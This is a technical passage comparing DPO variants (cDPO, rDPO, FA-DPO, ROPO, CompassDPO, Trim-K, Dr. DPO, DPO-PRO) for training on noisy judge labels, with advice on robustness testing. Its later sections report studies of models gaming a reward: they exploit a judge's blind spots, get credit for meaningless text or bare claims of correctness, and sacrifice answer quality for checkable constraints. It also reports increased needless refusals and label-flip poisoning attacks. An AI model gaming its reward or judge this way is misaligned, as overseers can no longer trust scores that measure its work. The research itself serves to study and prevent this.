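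An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explained that using `label_smoothing` with the default loss produces cDPO. The newer documentation mentions the setting only for rDPO and for EXO, another preference loss, for which the recommended value is 0.001. A developer who wants cDPO should therefore check the installed version's code to see whether the default loss still uses the setting. The similarly named `label_smoothing_factor` is a general training option, not the flip rate.

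Other libraries follow the older pattern. PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, a page in the torchtune documentation, describes `label_smoothing` as "encoding uncertainty about the labels" and gives its default as 0. Its list of loss types doesn't include rDPO. EasyDeL offers both `label_smoothing` and a "robust" loss type.

Hugging Face's recommended value of 0.1 for rDPO comes from the helpful-harmless experiment, so it isn't an estimate of the noise in other datasets. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing published papers also use a learning rate of 0.001 for rDPO, a thousand times the DPO trainer's default. Copying that rate to a much larger model would be risky. Developers using rDPO should watch the average margin, which TRL records during training. If it rises steadily while accuracy on held-out human labels stays flat or falls, that suggests the loss is only making the model more extreme.

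TRL documents `label_smoothing` as one number for a whole run, so soft labels for individual pairs require a custom loss. The change is small because the trainer already computes the margin, and the developer only needs to store q with each pair and use it to weight the two losses.

### Errors that a single flip rate cannot correct

Spurious pairs have no clean label for rDPO to recover. When their winners share a trait such as length, cDPO limits how far each pair pushes the model towards that trait, because it stops at a finite margin. rDPO pushes the model towards the trait harder than plain DPO does. If a developer counted every bad pair in the earlier example as a flip, they would set ε to 0.28, and rDPO would give each pair a weight of at least 0.64, however large its margin. Plain DPO's weight starts at 0.50 and falls as the margin grows.

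Systematic error can make rDPO worse than no correction at all. Suppose that, on one type of constraint, a judge prefers the worse response in 60% of the pairs where one response is truly better. With ε = 0.1, rDPO moves the target for the better response from 0.40 to 0.375, which strengthens the wrong preference. cDPO moves it to 0.42, which is still below 0.5. Both losses still favor the more frequent label, so neither can correct the preference when the judge is usually wrong.

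An average flip rate may fit none of the data, even where the judge is usually right. *RE-PO* (2026) criticises standard alignment methods for assuming that all labels are equally reliable, although annotators differ in expertise and may receive inconsistent instructions. Suppose the flip rate is 2% on four fifths of the pairs and 42% on the rest, which averages 10%, and that the true preference is 0.90 throughout. With ε = 0.1, rDPO's target is 0.98 on the cleaner pairs, which makes the model overconfident, and only 0.58 on the noisier ones, which leaves most of the noise uncorrected.

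## Losses for noise that varies from pair to pair

A judge's labels are far more reliable on some pairs than on others, so newer losses treat each pair separately instead of using a single flip rate, as cDPO and rDPO do. Some estimate the probability that each label is wrong. Others limit how much a suspicious pair can change the model, or account for a range of plausible preferences. Several beat DPO by a wide margin in their developers' own tests. However, those tests mostly use labels that researchers flipped on purpose, and none of the experiments described below trains on a judge's compliance labels. Many of these losses also treat the model's disagreement with a label as a sign of error, so they can reduce the influence of correct labels on constraints the model has not yet learned.

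### Why one flip rate fits badly

Instance-dependent noise is label error whose probability varies with the prompt and the responses. Judge noise is instance-dependent because judges do better on counts and formats than on style. The earlier example had easy constraints (s = 0.99, t = 0.95) and hard ones (s = 0.91, t = 0.35). When one response follows the constraint and the other violates it, the judge reverses 0.05% of the pairs it orders on easy constraints and 16% on hard ones, so the average of 4.5% is inaccurate for both groups.

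The flip rate also rises as the two responses get closer in quality. In the earlier five-constraint example, ranking by score reverses 12% of the pairs it orders when the worse response fails one constraint, but 1.6% when it fails three. These rates are illustrative, but any judge with independent errors on each label will show the same pattern.

### Learning a flip probability for each pair

FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues propose in *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives pair i its own flip probability ε_i. Its loss is

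−log[(1 − ε_i)·σ(m) + ε_i·σ(−m)],

the exact likelihood from the previous section with ε_i in place of ε. A small logistic model supplies the probability:

ε_i = σ(a·h_i + b).

Here h_i is a list of six features of the pair, and training fits the weights a and b. The features are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and implicit rewards (β times the log-probability ratio to the reference model). The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate but must choose features that predict which pairs the judge mislabels. For compliance labels, the type of constraint would be an obvious feature to add.

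The next table shows how much a pair counts in training at several estimated flip probabilities. At m = −3, the model's ranking of the pair strongly contradicts the label.

| Estimated flip probability | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as DPO) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.12 |

A disputed label thus keeps most of its weight if labels on similar pairs are usually right, but almost none if they are often wrong. If their error rate is above 0.5, the weight turns negative, and training pushes the model towards the opposite of the labelled order.

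A single label cannot show whether a flip occurred. If the model gives the labelled order a probability of 0.9 and the flip probability is 0.25, that label should appear 70% of the time. A true preference probability of 0.7 with no flips gives the same rate. FA-DPO can separate the two explanations only because its flip model has seven parameters, too few to single out individual pairs. It can assign a high flip probability to a hard but correctly labelled pair only if it does the same for other pairs with similar features. This protection fails when the hard pairs have similar features themselves, for example because difficult constraints tend to produce long responses.

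Training starts with ordinary DPO, so that the language model has some basis for disagreeing with labels, and then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the language model. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% without the initial DPO stage and 97% to 99% with it. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are already accurate, and that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip model is accurate. Neither proof covers the usual case, in which both models start out inaccurate.

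The six features are also limited because they stay the same when the two responses swap places. FA-DPO can learn that a judge often errs on pairs of long responses, but it cannot learn that a length-biased judge's labels are less trustworthy when they favour the longer response.

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues created the noise themselves. They used a random logistic model of the same kinds of features and flipped every pair that it gave a flip probability above 0.8. They then gave FA-DPO only the length features, so its flip model would not match the real one exactly. The task was general chat quality, not instruction compliance. They had first removed the UltraFeedback pairs with close scores, which are the pairs a real judge would most often get wrong.

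With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO, compared with 65.0% after DPO, 65.7% after cDPO and 64.0% after rDPO. FA-DPO scored 78.8% with 20% flipped, so doubling the noise did not reduce its accuracy. This suggests that flips determined by a pair's features are easy to find, but a judge's mistakes are probably less predictable.

One test used the original UltraFeedback labels, which come from GPT-4 and so contain a real judge's errors. FA-DPO raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small model, from 68.2% to 73.1%. Its win rate against the model before preference training was 66.9%, about the same as DPO's 67.0%. The test labels also come from GPT-4, so the higher accuracy does not show that FA-DPO corrected GPT-4's mistakes.

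### Learning how reliable each source is

*RE-PO* estimates the reliability of each annotator instead. If η is the probability that an annotator's label is correct, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular label is correct as

w_i = η·σ(m) / [η·σ(m) + (1 − η)·σ(−m)].

Training then uses w_i as a soft label. RE-PO then resets η to the average w_i over the annotator's labels and repeats the cycle. This is expectation-maximisation, which Dawid-Skene also uses. For a given flip probability, the first training step after each update of w_i is identical to FA-DPO's. The methods differ in that FA-DPO gets that probability from features of the pair, while RE-PO gets it from the annotator's record.

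With a single judge, RE-PO learns only one flip rate. A developer could treat each constraint type as a separate annotator, so that RE-PO estimates the judge's reliability separately for word counts and for tone.

Pooling many labels helps hard but correctly labelled pairs keep their weight. Suppose the model gives the labelled order a probability of only 0.05. If the model agrees with nearly all of this judge's other labels and η is 0.99, w_i is still 0.84 and training keeps pushing the model towards the label. If η is 0.90, w_i falls to 0.32.

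Splitting the labels by constraint type weakens this protection, because one type may contain mostly hard pairs. Suppose the labels for one type are right, but the model gives every labelled order a probability of 0.3. If η starts at 0.90 and the language model is held fixed, four updates lower η to 0.79, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.23. RE-PO would then treat a good source as worse than random. In practice the language model also moves towards the labels between updates, so the result depends on whether the model or η changes faster. Conversely, a model that memorises its training pairs agrees with every label, so η rises towards 1 even if the judge is poor. A developer could use some human-checked pairs of each type to set a starting value for η and detect either failure.

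### Giving less weight to pairs the model rejects

ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, needs no flip rate and no information about the source. It adds a second term to the DPO loss:

[4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + α·σ(−m)].

The new term is α times the probability the model gives to the reverse order, so it never exceeds α, however wrong the label looks. On its own, this term would teach the model the same order with or without random flips, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. It would also turn a true preference of 0.6 into near certainty, which is one reason Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss. With their main setting, α = 14, a pair's weight is highest when the model gives the two orders almost equal probability, and it falls to about a quarter of that peak when the model strongly favors the reverse order.

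ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss after each round of training. On Reddit summaries with randomly flipped labels, 60% of the discarded pairs had flipped labels, compared with 34% when pairs were selected by DPO's loss. The other 40% of ROPO's discards had their original labels, some of which may have been wrong.

ROPO samples new responses from the model so that it doesn't lose the prompts of discarded pairs. It pairs the new responses with the original ones, labels the original as better in each pair, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This could be harmful for compliance data, because the label is reversed if both original responses broke a constraint and the new one follows it.

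Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on chat and summarisation data with 0%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels flipped at random. The table shows how each part of the method changed the win rate of Mistral-7B on a version of UltraFeedback.

| Training | No added flips | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 82.7 |
| With the new loss term | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| With filtering as well | 89.4 | 88.1 |
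| With new pairs as well | 91.1 | 87.7 |

The paper describes filtering as the most effective part, but in this table the loss term gives the larger gain under heavy noise. The new pairs help only with few or no added flips.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) replaces such fixed formulas with a learned weighting function. The inner level of training updates the language model on weighted pairs, and the outer level adjusts those weights to improve a separate objective.

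### Controlling each batch

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), called wDPO in an earlier version, starts from the observation that a few pairs with negative margins can dominate DPO's updates once most other margins have grown. It uses the margins and losses in the current batch to limit both the direction and the size of each pair's contribution.

The first control mixes in the loss for the reverse order, as cDPO does, but replaces ε with a separate mixing weight w_i for each pair. Most pairs get w_i = 0, and the pairs with the most negative margins get positive weights, which average at most 0.3 over the batch. The formula can reverse a label completely, although Liu and colleagues call the mixing soft. If one pair's margin is negative and more than 1 below every other margin in a batch of ordinary size, that pair gets w_i = 1. This is nearly the same as deleting the pair, because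 a model that strongly prefers the reverse order has almost nothing more to learn from it. At m = −4, the pair's gradient weight changes from 0.98 to −0.02.

The second control acts on the 30% of pairs with the highest losses in the batch. If τ is the loss at which that group begins, it replaces a loss ℓ with

(1 − λ_i)·ℓ + λ_i·τ,

where λ_i is larger for pairs further above τ. If the training code treats λ_i and τ as constants, the pair keeps a share 1 − λ_i of its gradient. With the published settings, a pair with the average excess keeps about 13% when the batch's margins are balanced around zero, and about half once most margins are clearly positive. Pairs far above the threshold keep nothing. In a test of each control alone, the second improved results more than the first.

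CompassDPO needs a warm-up and batches large enough for stable statistics, but it does not need a flip rate. The first control stays off for the first 30% of training, because early margins are unreliable. Without this delay, the method could do worse than plain DPO. However, results got worse when Liu and colleagues placed all the flipped pairs in the warm-up, though they stayed above DPO's. A developer should therefore shuffle the data, so that the pairs for one difficult constraint type do not all come first. Training takes about as long as with DPO.

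### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume that an attacker flips up to K labels to steer the model. Like the error bound for rDPO, their analysis assumes a log-linear policy built on fixed features. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response. The gradient of the DPO loss is −βσ(−m)v with the original label and βσ(m)v with the flipped one. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, a flip always changes the gradient by

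**βv**,

whatever the model has learned so far. A developer can therefore calculate the possible damage of each flip, β times the length of v, before training begins.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest score. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives less weight to those ranked higher. Both need an upper bound on the number of flipped labels. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method discards good data.

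Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers, using a linear model on fixed text embeddings instead of a language model. They measured how far the trained policy's probabilities diverged from those of a policy trained on clean labels. When an attacker flipped the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, because with K = 48,000 it removes exactly those pairs. Trimming reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118 when the attacker chose flips to reach a particular target and both methods had the same regularisation added.

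Trim-K is poorly suited to judge noise. It discards the pairs with the highest scores, and a pair scores high when its two responses have very different features. Judges err most often when the responses comply almost equally well. If those responses also have similar features, Trim-K would keep the doubtful pairs and discard the clear ones. If errors are unrelated to the score, trimming removes flipped and correct pairs in equal proportion, so the flip rate stays the same.

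### Preparing for a range of preferences

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for a set of data distributions near the observed one, in case the observed one is misleading. Two preference losses use this idea in very different ways.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO on the grounds that methods which estimate a noise rate may overlook complex noise. For a batch of B pairs, its loss is

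−β′ · log[(1/B) · Σ σ(m_i)^(1/β′)].

This loss becomes ordinary DPO when β′ is very large. Smaller values give less weight to pairs with a high loss. At β′ = 1, a pair's weight is proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same for m = 3 and m = −3. Under DPO, a reversed label at m = −3 counts twenty times as much as a correct one at m = 3. Here they count equally, so the correct labels outweigh the reversed ones if there are more of them. The paper motivates the method by showing that DPO's performance drops when 10% or 30% of labels are flipped at random. The developer must choose β′ but not a flip rate.

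DPO-PRO, from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), considers uncertainty only in the preference itself. It starts from an estimated probability q that the first response is better and trains on the worst case among the probabilities near q. A closely related paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), defines "near" by the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. With two outcomes, the condition for a probability p is

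(p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] ≤ ρ,

so p may differ from q by at most κ = √(ρq(1 − q)). The two orders' losses differ by exactly m, so the worst case adds a simple penalty to the soft-label loss:

q·L(w, l) + (1 − q)·L(l, w) + κ·|m|.

The penalty is largest for uncertain preferences and vanishes when q is 0 or 1. With ρ = 0.04, the target falls to 0.84 for a pair with q = 0.90 and to 0.61 for a pair with q = 0.70. For q = 0.55, the best margin is exactly zero, so the loss treats the pair as a tie.

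This makes DPO-PRO one of the few losses here that can handle spurious pairs sensibly. *PLC-DPO* criticises earlier robust losses for dealing less explicitly with pairs that carry no preference. But DPO-PRO depends on q, and with hard labels q is always 1 and the loss is plain DPO. If a judge is confidently wrong, the penalty is too small to help.

The public-health paper argues that collecting more data will not settle preferences about ambiguous goals, such as a request to "prioritize older individuals". Its task is to design reward functions that match such goals, which is somewhat like judging compliance with subjective constraints. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO-PRO was more robust to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants on this task and on standard benchmarks.

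### Comparing the losses

In the most useful direct comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of safety preferences and flipped 0% to 30% of the training labels at random. The first figure in each cell of the table is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's preferred response. The second is the percentage of responses that a separate safety judge called unsafe.

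| Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 / 57.1 | 45.1 / 60.8 | 43.2 / 66.3 | 41.8 / 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 / 60.3 | 44.4 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 67.0 | 42.7 / 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 / 57.8 | 46.3 / 59.0 | 44.1 / 60.9 | 43.0 / 65.7 |
| IPO | 45.3 / 61.7 | 43.6 / 62.5 | 43.4 / 65.9 | 42.2 / 68.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 / 17.0 | 56.6 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 / 13.0 | 58.2 / 17.0 | 56.5 / 18.9 | 55.1 / 22.1 |

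CompassDPO and Dr. DPO are far ahead at every flip rate, including zero, so their lead cannot come mainly from resisting the added flips. The original labels may already be noisy, or DPO may have trained too little. The model's win rate was 40.2% before preference training, and DPO raised it by only four points. Between 0% and 30% flips, CompassDPO lost 4.8 points and DPO lost 2.4, but CompassDPO kept about three quarters of its gain over the starting model, while DPO kept about two fifths.

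Results on larger models also fit the undertraining explanation. On Llama-3-8B with no added flips, win rates increased with how strongly the loss pushes the model, from 59.5% for cDPO to 69.2% for DPO and 82.1% for rDPO. CompassDPO reached 84.0%, which is 14.8 points above DPO but only 1.9 points above rDPO.

The safety task may also exaggerate the differences, because a model can score well by refusing more requests. On Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO refused more harmless requests than DPO did, though fewer than Dr. DPO. The differences were much smaller in a test on helpfulness preferences without added flips, with win rates of 78.1% for DPO, 80.8% for Dr. DPO and 81.3% for CompassDPO.

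These studies also provide newer evidence on cDPO and rDPO. The next table gives win rates, which can be compared only within a row because the opponents and judges differ between rows.

| Study and model | Flipped labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | The study's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, chat | 40%, random | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, summaries | 40%, random | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 79.2 |
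| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 40%, by features | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 68.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, safety | 30%, random | 41.8 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 55.1 |

rDPO did better than DPO in all three tests with random flips, which are the errors it corrects, but usually by about a point. It brought no benefit when the flips depended on the pair. cDPO was inconsistent, and in one case far worse than DPO. In every study the new loss won, as is usual when its developers choose the tests and tune the method. Liu and colleagues used the settings that the original papers recommend for the older losses. If this means ε = 0.1 for rDPO, it corrected too little at 20% and 30% flips.

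### Correct labels that look like noise

The main objection to these methods is that a correct label on an unfamiliar constraint can look like a wrong one. Suppose the more fluent sentence is preferred in most pairs, but in a few, an awkward sentence that avoids the letter e is preferred to a fluent one that contains it. Those few labels are correct, and the model can learn the ban only from them. But it may still rank the fluent sentence higher because of what it learned from the other pairs.

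The table shows how much weight such a pair gets as its margin falls. The Dr. DPO weights are for a batch with an average σ(m) of 0.5.

| Loss | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| FA-DPO or RE-PO, flip probability 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The objection is weaker for constraints that are merely new to the model, because every margin is zero at the start of training and all these losses give such pairs substantial weight. The problem arises if other pairs push the margin down before the model has learned from the few that teach the constraint. The risk is greatest for rare constraints and for those the judge usually gets wrong. If a judge misorders 60% of the pairs of one type, the correct 40% are the outliers, and these losses can suppress them.

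Liu and colleagues compared their soft limit with a version that removed the high-loss pairs completely. Removal made the model slightly safer, but it lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and conversation and increased needless refusals. They conclude that many high-loss pairs contain useful information. This result supports the objection to deleting pairs. Their own method only partly answers that objection, because its limit can remove most or all of a pair's gradient.

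They also checked the 1,469 pairs that received a mixing weight in the direction control. A separate reward model scored the labelled winner below the labelled loser in 1,328 of them (90%). This is better evidence that the method finds doubtful labels. However, a general reward model may share the trained model's preference for fluent text, in which case it would also reject a correct label based on a forbidden letter. Wen and colleagues found on IF-RewardBench that such reward models rank responses poorly by compliance.

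Liang and colleagues use the new pairs to recover discarded prompts, but those pairs do not restore the lost label. The prompt about the letter e would return with a pair that the model already finds easy, and that pair may have nothing to do with the ban. Xu and colleagues have a stronger defence in principle, because FA-DPO can keep treating a disputed label as reliable if the labels on similar pairs are reliable. It clearly separated flipped from unflipped pairs in their experiments, but the flips followed the kind of rule that the method assumes.

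None of these replies tests the case that matters most for compliance, in which the correct labels for a constraint are a small minority that contradicts the rest of the data. A developer can look for this case during training by recording the weight of every pair and averaging the weights by constraint type. If one type has an unusually low average, people should check a sample of its labels. If most of them are correct, the developer can exempt that type from the reweighting and train on it with plain DPO.

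## Testing whether the trained model withstood the noise

Random noise usually does little harm to a trained model until a large share of the labels is wrong. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The judge's scores then rise without any improvement in compliance, so a developer can't rely on them to decide whether cDPO, rDPO or filtering helped. A useful test compares several trained models, adds known errors to the training labels, and has people, programs and a second judge score the results.

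### What random noise costs

Liang and colleagues repeat a common warning that ten percentage points more noise can lower DPO's win rate by thirty points. The figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), in which Gao, Alon and Metzler trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summarisation and dialogue. They used a larger reward model to define the true order of each pair, so they could set the noise rate exactly. They then measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before DPO.

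The loss of 20 to 30 points appeared only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. The paper's abstract omits this condition, which may be why others omit it too. The results are mainly of historical interest because the model is small and old, but there is reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because random flips at rate ε shrink a preference's distance from 50:50 by the factor 1 − 2ε. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 removes all of it.

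Gao and colleagues also report that three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal rates: uniformly random flips, flips that were more common on close pairs, and random errors in each response's score. None of these consistently favoured one kind of response, so the finding doesn't extend to a judge that does. Removing low-confidence pairs helped against the last two kinds but not against uniformly random flips. The confidence scores came from the same reward model that defined the true order, an advantage no real filter has.

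*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures win rates against a model trained with DPO on clean labels for two passes through the data, so 50% means no loss. As the share of flipped labels rose in three steps, DPO's win rate after two passes fell to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. After only one pass on clean labels, it was 37.8%. Stopping one pass early lowered the win rate more than the middle level of noise did, so if a comparison undertrains one method, readers could easily mistake the effect for a difference in robustness.

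### The imperfect-verifier study

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026) found even smaller losses at moderate noise, but it covers reinforcement learning on programming and science questions, not DPO on compliance. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to solve 374 short Python problems. Its reward was the share of three unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output) that each solution passed, which resembles a checklist score. With a set probability, Plesner and colleagues inverted every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems, using the correct test results.

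| Chance of inversion | Runs | Average late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (very wide) |

The model scored 0.487 before training, so it kept most of its gain even with 40% noise. But the intervals are consistent with a loss of almost three points at 20% noise, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim that any noise level is safe in general. On graduate-level science questions, the model's best score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.603 with 30% noise, but each figure comes from a single run.

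This noise does less harm than wrong labels in a preference dataset. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors partly cancelled over repeated passes. A reversed DPO pair stays reversed, and the model can memorise it. Inverting all the attempts at a problem together also preserves more information than scattered errors do. The researchers also tried flipping each test result independently with a 10% chance, which is closer to a judge that errs on separate constraints. The final score was then 0.852, compared with 0.883 for whole-group inversions at the same rate and 0.884 for clean rewards. The 0.852 comes from only two runs, but it suggests the table understates the harm from scattered errors.

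Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so a high s did not prevent the second model's decline. The rising rewards and falling score are consistent with the model exploiting the judge, but they don't prove it, because there was only one run per judge and the rewards came from different problems than the true scores.

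### Why consistent errors do more harm

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) models reinforcement learning with random errors, which multiply the average training signal by s + t − 1. They shrink the expected gap between two scores by the same factor. The trained model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly, and nothing it writes can make a random error more likely.

When a judge's systematic error depends on the response's format or a keyword, the model can earn more reward by using it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stalls or falls. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could slow training, stop it at a lower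 level of performance or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. An overall error rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a model would exploit. They trained a small model on maths problems with a judge as its only source of reward. The judges sometimes accepted meaningless text or a bare claim of correctness as a right answer. For each such pattern, the researchers multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs on hard problems,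 but exploited one with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three.

The starting model almost never produced these patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to an earlier stage of its training. Without this addition, they saw no exploitation in 300 training steps. The study is therefore better evidence of which weakness comes first than of how often exploitation occurs in practice.

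A developer can use the same product to rank a judge's blind spots before preference training. Suppose 20% of candidate responses exceed a length limit and the judge misses 10% of these violations, while 5% have the wrong tone and the judge misses 80% of these. The products are 2% for length and 4% for tone, so tone is the greater risk even though length violations are four times as common. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the model less opportunity to find new weaknesses in the judge than reinforcement learning does. The risk grows if the developer samples new responses from the trained model and has the same judge label them for another round of training.

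Even an exact checker can be exploited if it covers only part of what the user wants. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to satisfy constraints that programs can check. Across five set-ups, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training. The programs checked the constraints correctly, but the reward did not depend on whether the response answered the question.

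### Training comparable models

In a fair comparison, every method starts from the same model and the same judge-labelled pairs. Suppose the developer has 20,000 pairs and the filter keeps 12,000.

| Model | Training pairs | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Whether preference training helped at all |
| Plain DPO | Random 12,000 | The baseline for the other methods |
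| cDPO | The same random 12,000 | The effect of smoothing |
| rDPO | The same random 12,000 | The effect of correcting for random flips |
| DPO on filtered pairs | The 12,000 that the filter keeps | The effect of cleaner labels |
| Plain DPO on everything | All 20,000 | Whether the discarded pairs were worth keeping |

Gao and colleagues deliberately did not replace the pairs that their filter removed, so their results combine the effect of cleaner labels with the effect of having fewer of them. Using filtered and random sets of equal size avoids this, but the last row is still necessary because a developer who decides against filtering will use all the data. The developer should also compare the mix of constraint types in the two sets, since a filter often removes the difficult ones.

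Each method needs the same amount of tuning. If cDPO gets twelve combinations of learning rate, β, number of passes and ε, plain DPO should get twelve combinations of its own three settings. cDPO weakens each pair's push towards the response labelled as preferred and rDPO strengthens it, so one shared learning rate will favour one of them. The developer should choose the settings on validation data with labels from people or programs, because labels from the original judge would favour the model that best reproduces the judge's mistakes.

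The rule for choosing a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) must also be the same for all methods. Taking each run's best test score can hide a collapse later in training. At 50% noise, Plesner and colleagues' runs reached an average peak score of 0.599 but averaged 0.355 over two late checkpoints.

Runs with different random seeds show how much of the difference between methods could be luck. In Plesner and colleagues' late scores, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 to 1.8 points at noise rates up to 30%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two methods is about ±3.4 points with three seeds each, ±2.2 with five and ±1.4 with ten. rDPO's advantage over DPO in published tests is often only about a point, which is too small to detect with three seeds. Using the same seeds and data order for every method, and comparing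 the methods seed by seed, may narrow the margin. More seeds do not make up for a small test set, so the developer should also resample the test instructions when calculating the interval.

### Adding known errors

Adding flips to the training labels shows how steeply each method degrades. *PLC-DPO* swaps the preferred and rejected responses with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and trains every method on the same corrupted data at each rate. Liu and colleagues use a similar design and keep the test data clean. Nesting the flips, so that pairs flipped at 10% remain flipped at 20%, also helps because the curves then differ less by chance.

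The added flips combine with those already present. If the audited rate is ε₀ and the developer flips a random share η, the new rate is

ε = ε₀ + η(1 − 2ε₀).

If ε₀ is 0.03, flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels raises the total flip rate to about 12%, 22% or 31%. One set of rDPO runs should use these new rates as ε, and a second set should keep ε at 0.03 to show what happens when the estimate is too low. cDPO's ε also covers half of the spurious pairs, so it starts at 0.15 in the earlier example and rises to 0.22 after 10% added flips.

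The slope also gives an estimate of how much the original reversals lowered compliance. Suppose DPO loses two points of compliance when the flip rate rises from 3% to 12%. If the drop is roughly proportional to the flip rate at these low rates, the original 3% lowered compliance by about 0.7 points. A better correction for random flips could recover little more than that, so the developer might gain more by working on spurious pairs or blind spots.

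Random flips test only for random error, so the developer should also simulate a blind spot on a constraint that a program can check. For example, the developer could use a program to find every forbidden word, then mark the constraint as followed whenever the word appears only in the second half of the response. One model would train on these labels, and a control model would train on labels with the same number of missed violations chosen at random. If the first model puts a larger share of its forbidden words in the second half than the control does, it has learned the blind spot. A method that withstands 30% random flips but fails this test offers little protection against a judge's consistent mistakes.

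### Scoring the trained models

People, programs, a second judge and the labelling judge should all score responses to the same held-out instructions, so that the labelling judge's verdicts can be compared with the others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a good example of a second judge by checking the training judge against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel and the training judge use the same prompts and criteria, so any gap between their verdicts comes from the judges. Measured against human graders in medicine and science, the panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, and the paper treats them as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

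The second judge should be accurate and share few errors with the labelling judge on the audit sample. Choosing a model from a different company does not guarantee this. Both judges use the same checklist, so neither will detect a requirement missing from it. The human raters should therefore see the original instruction and report any requirements the checklist leaves out.

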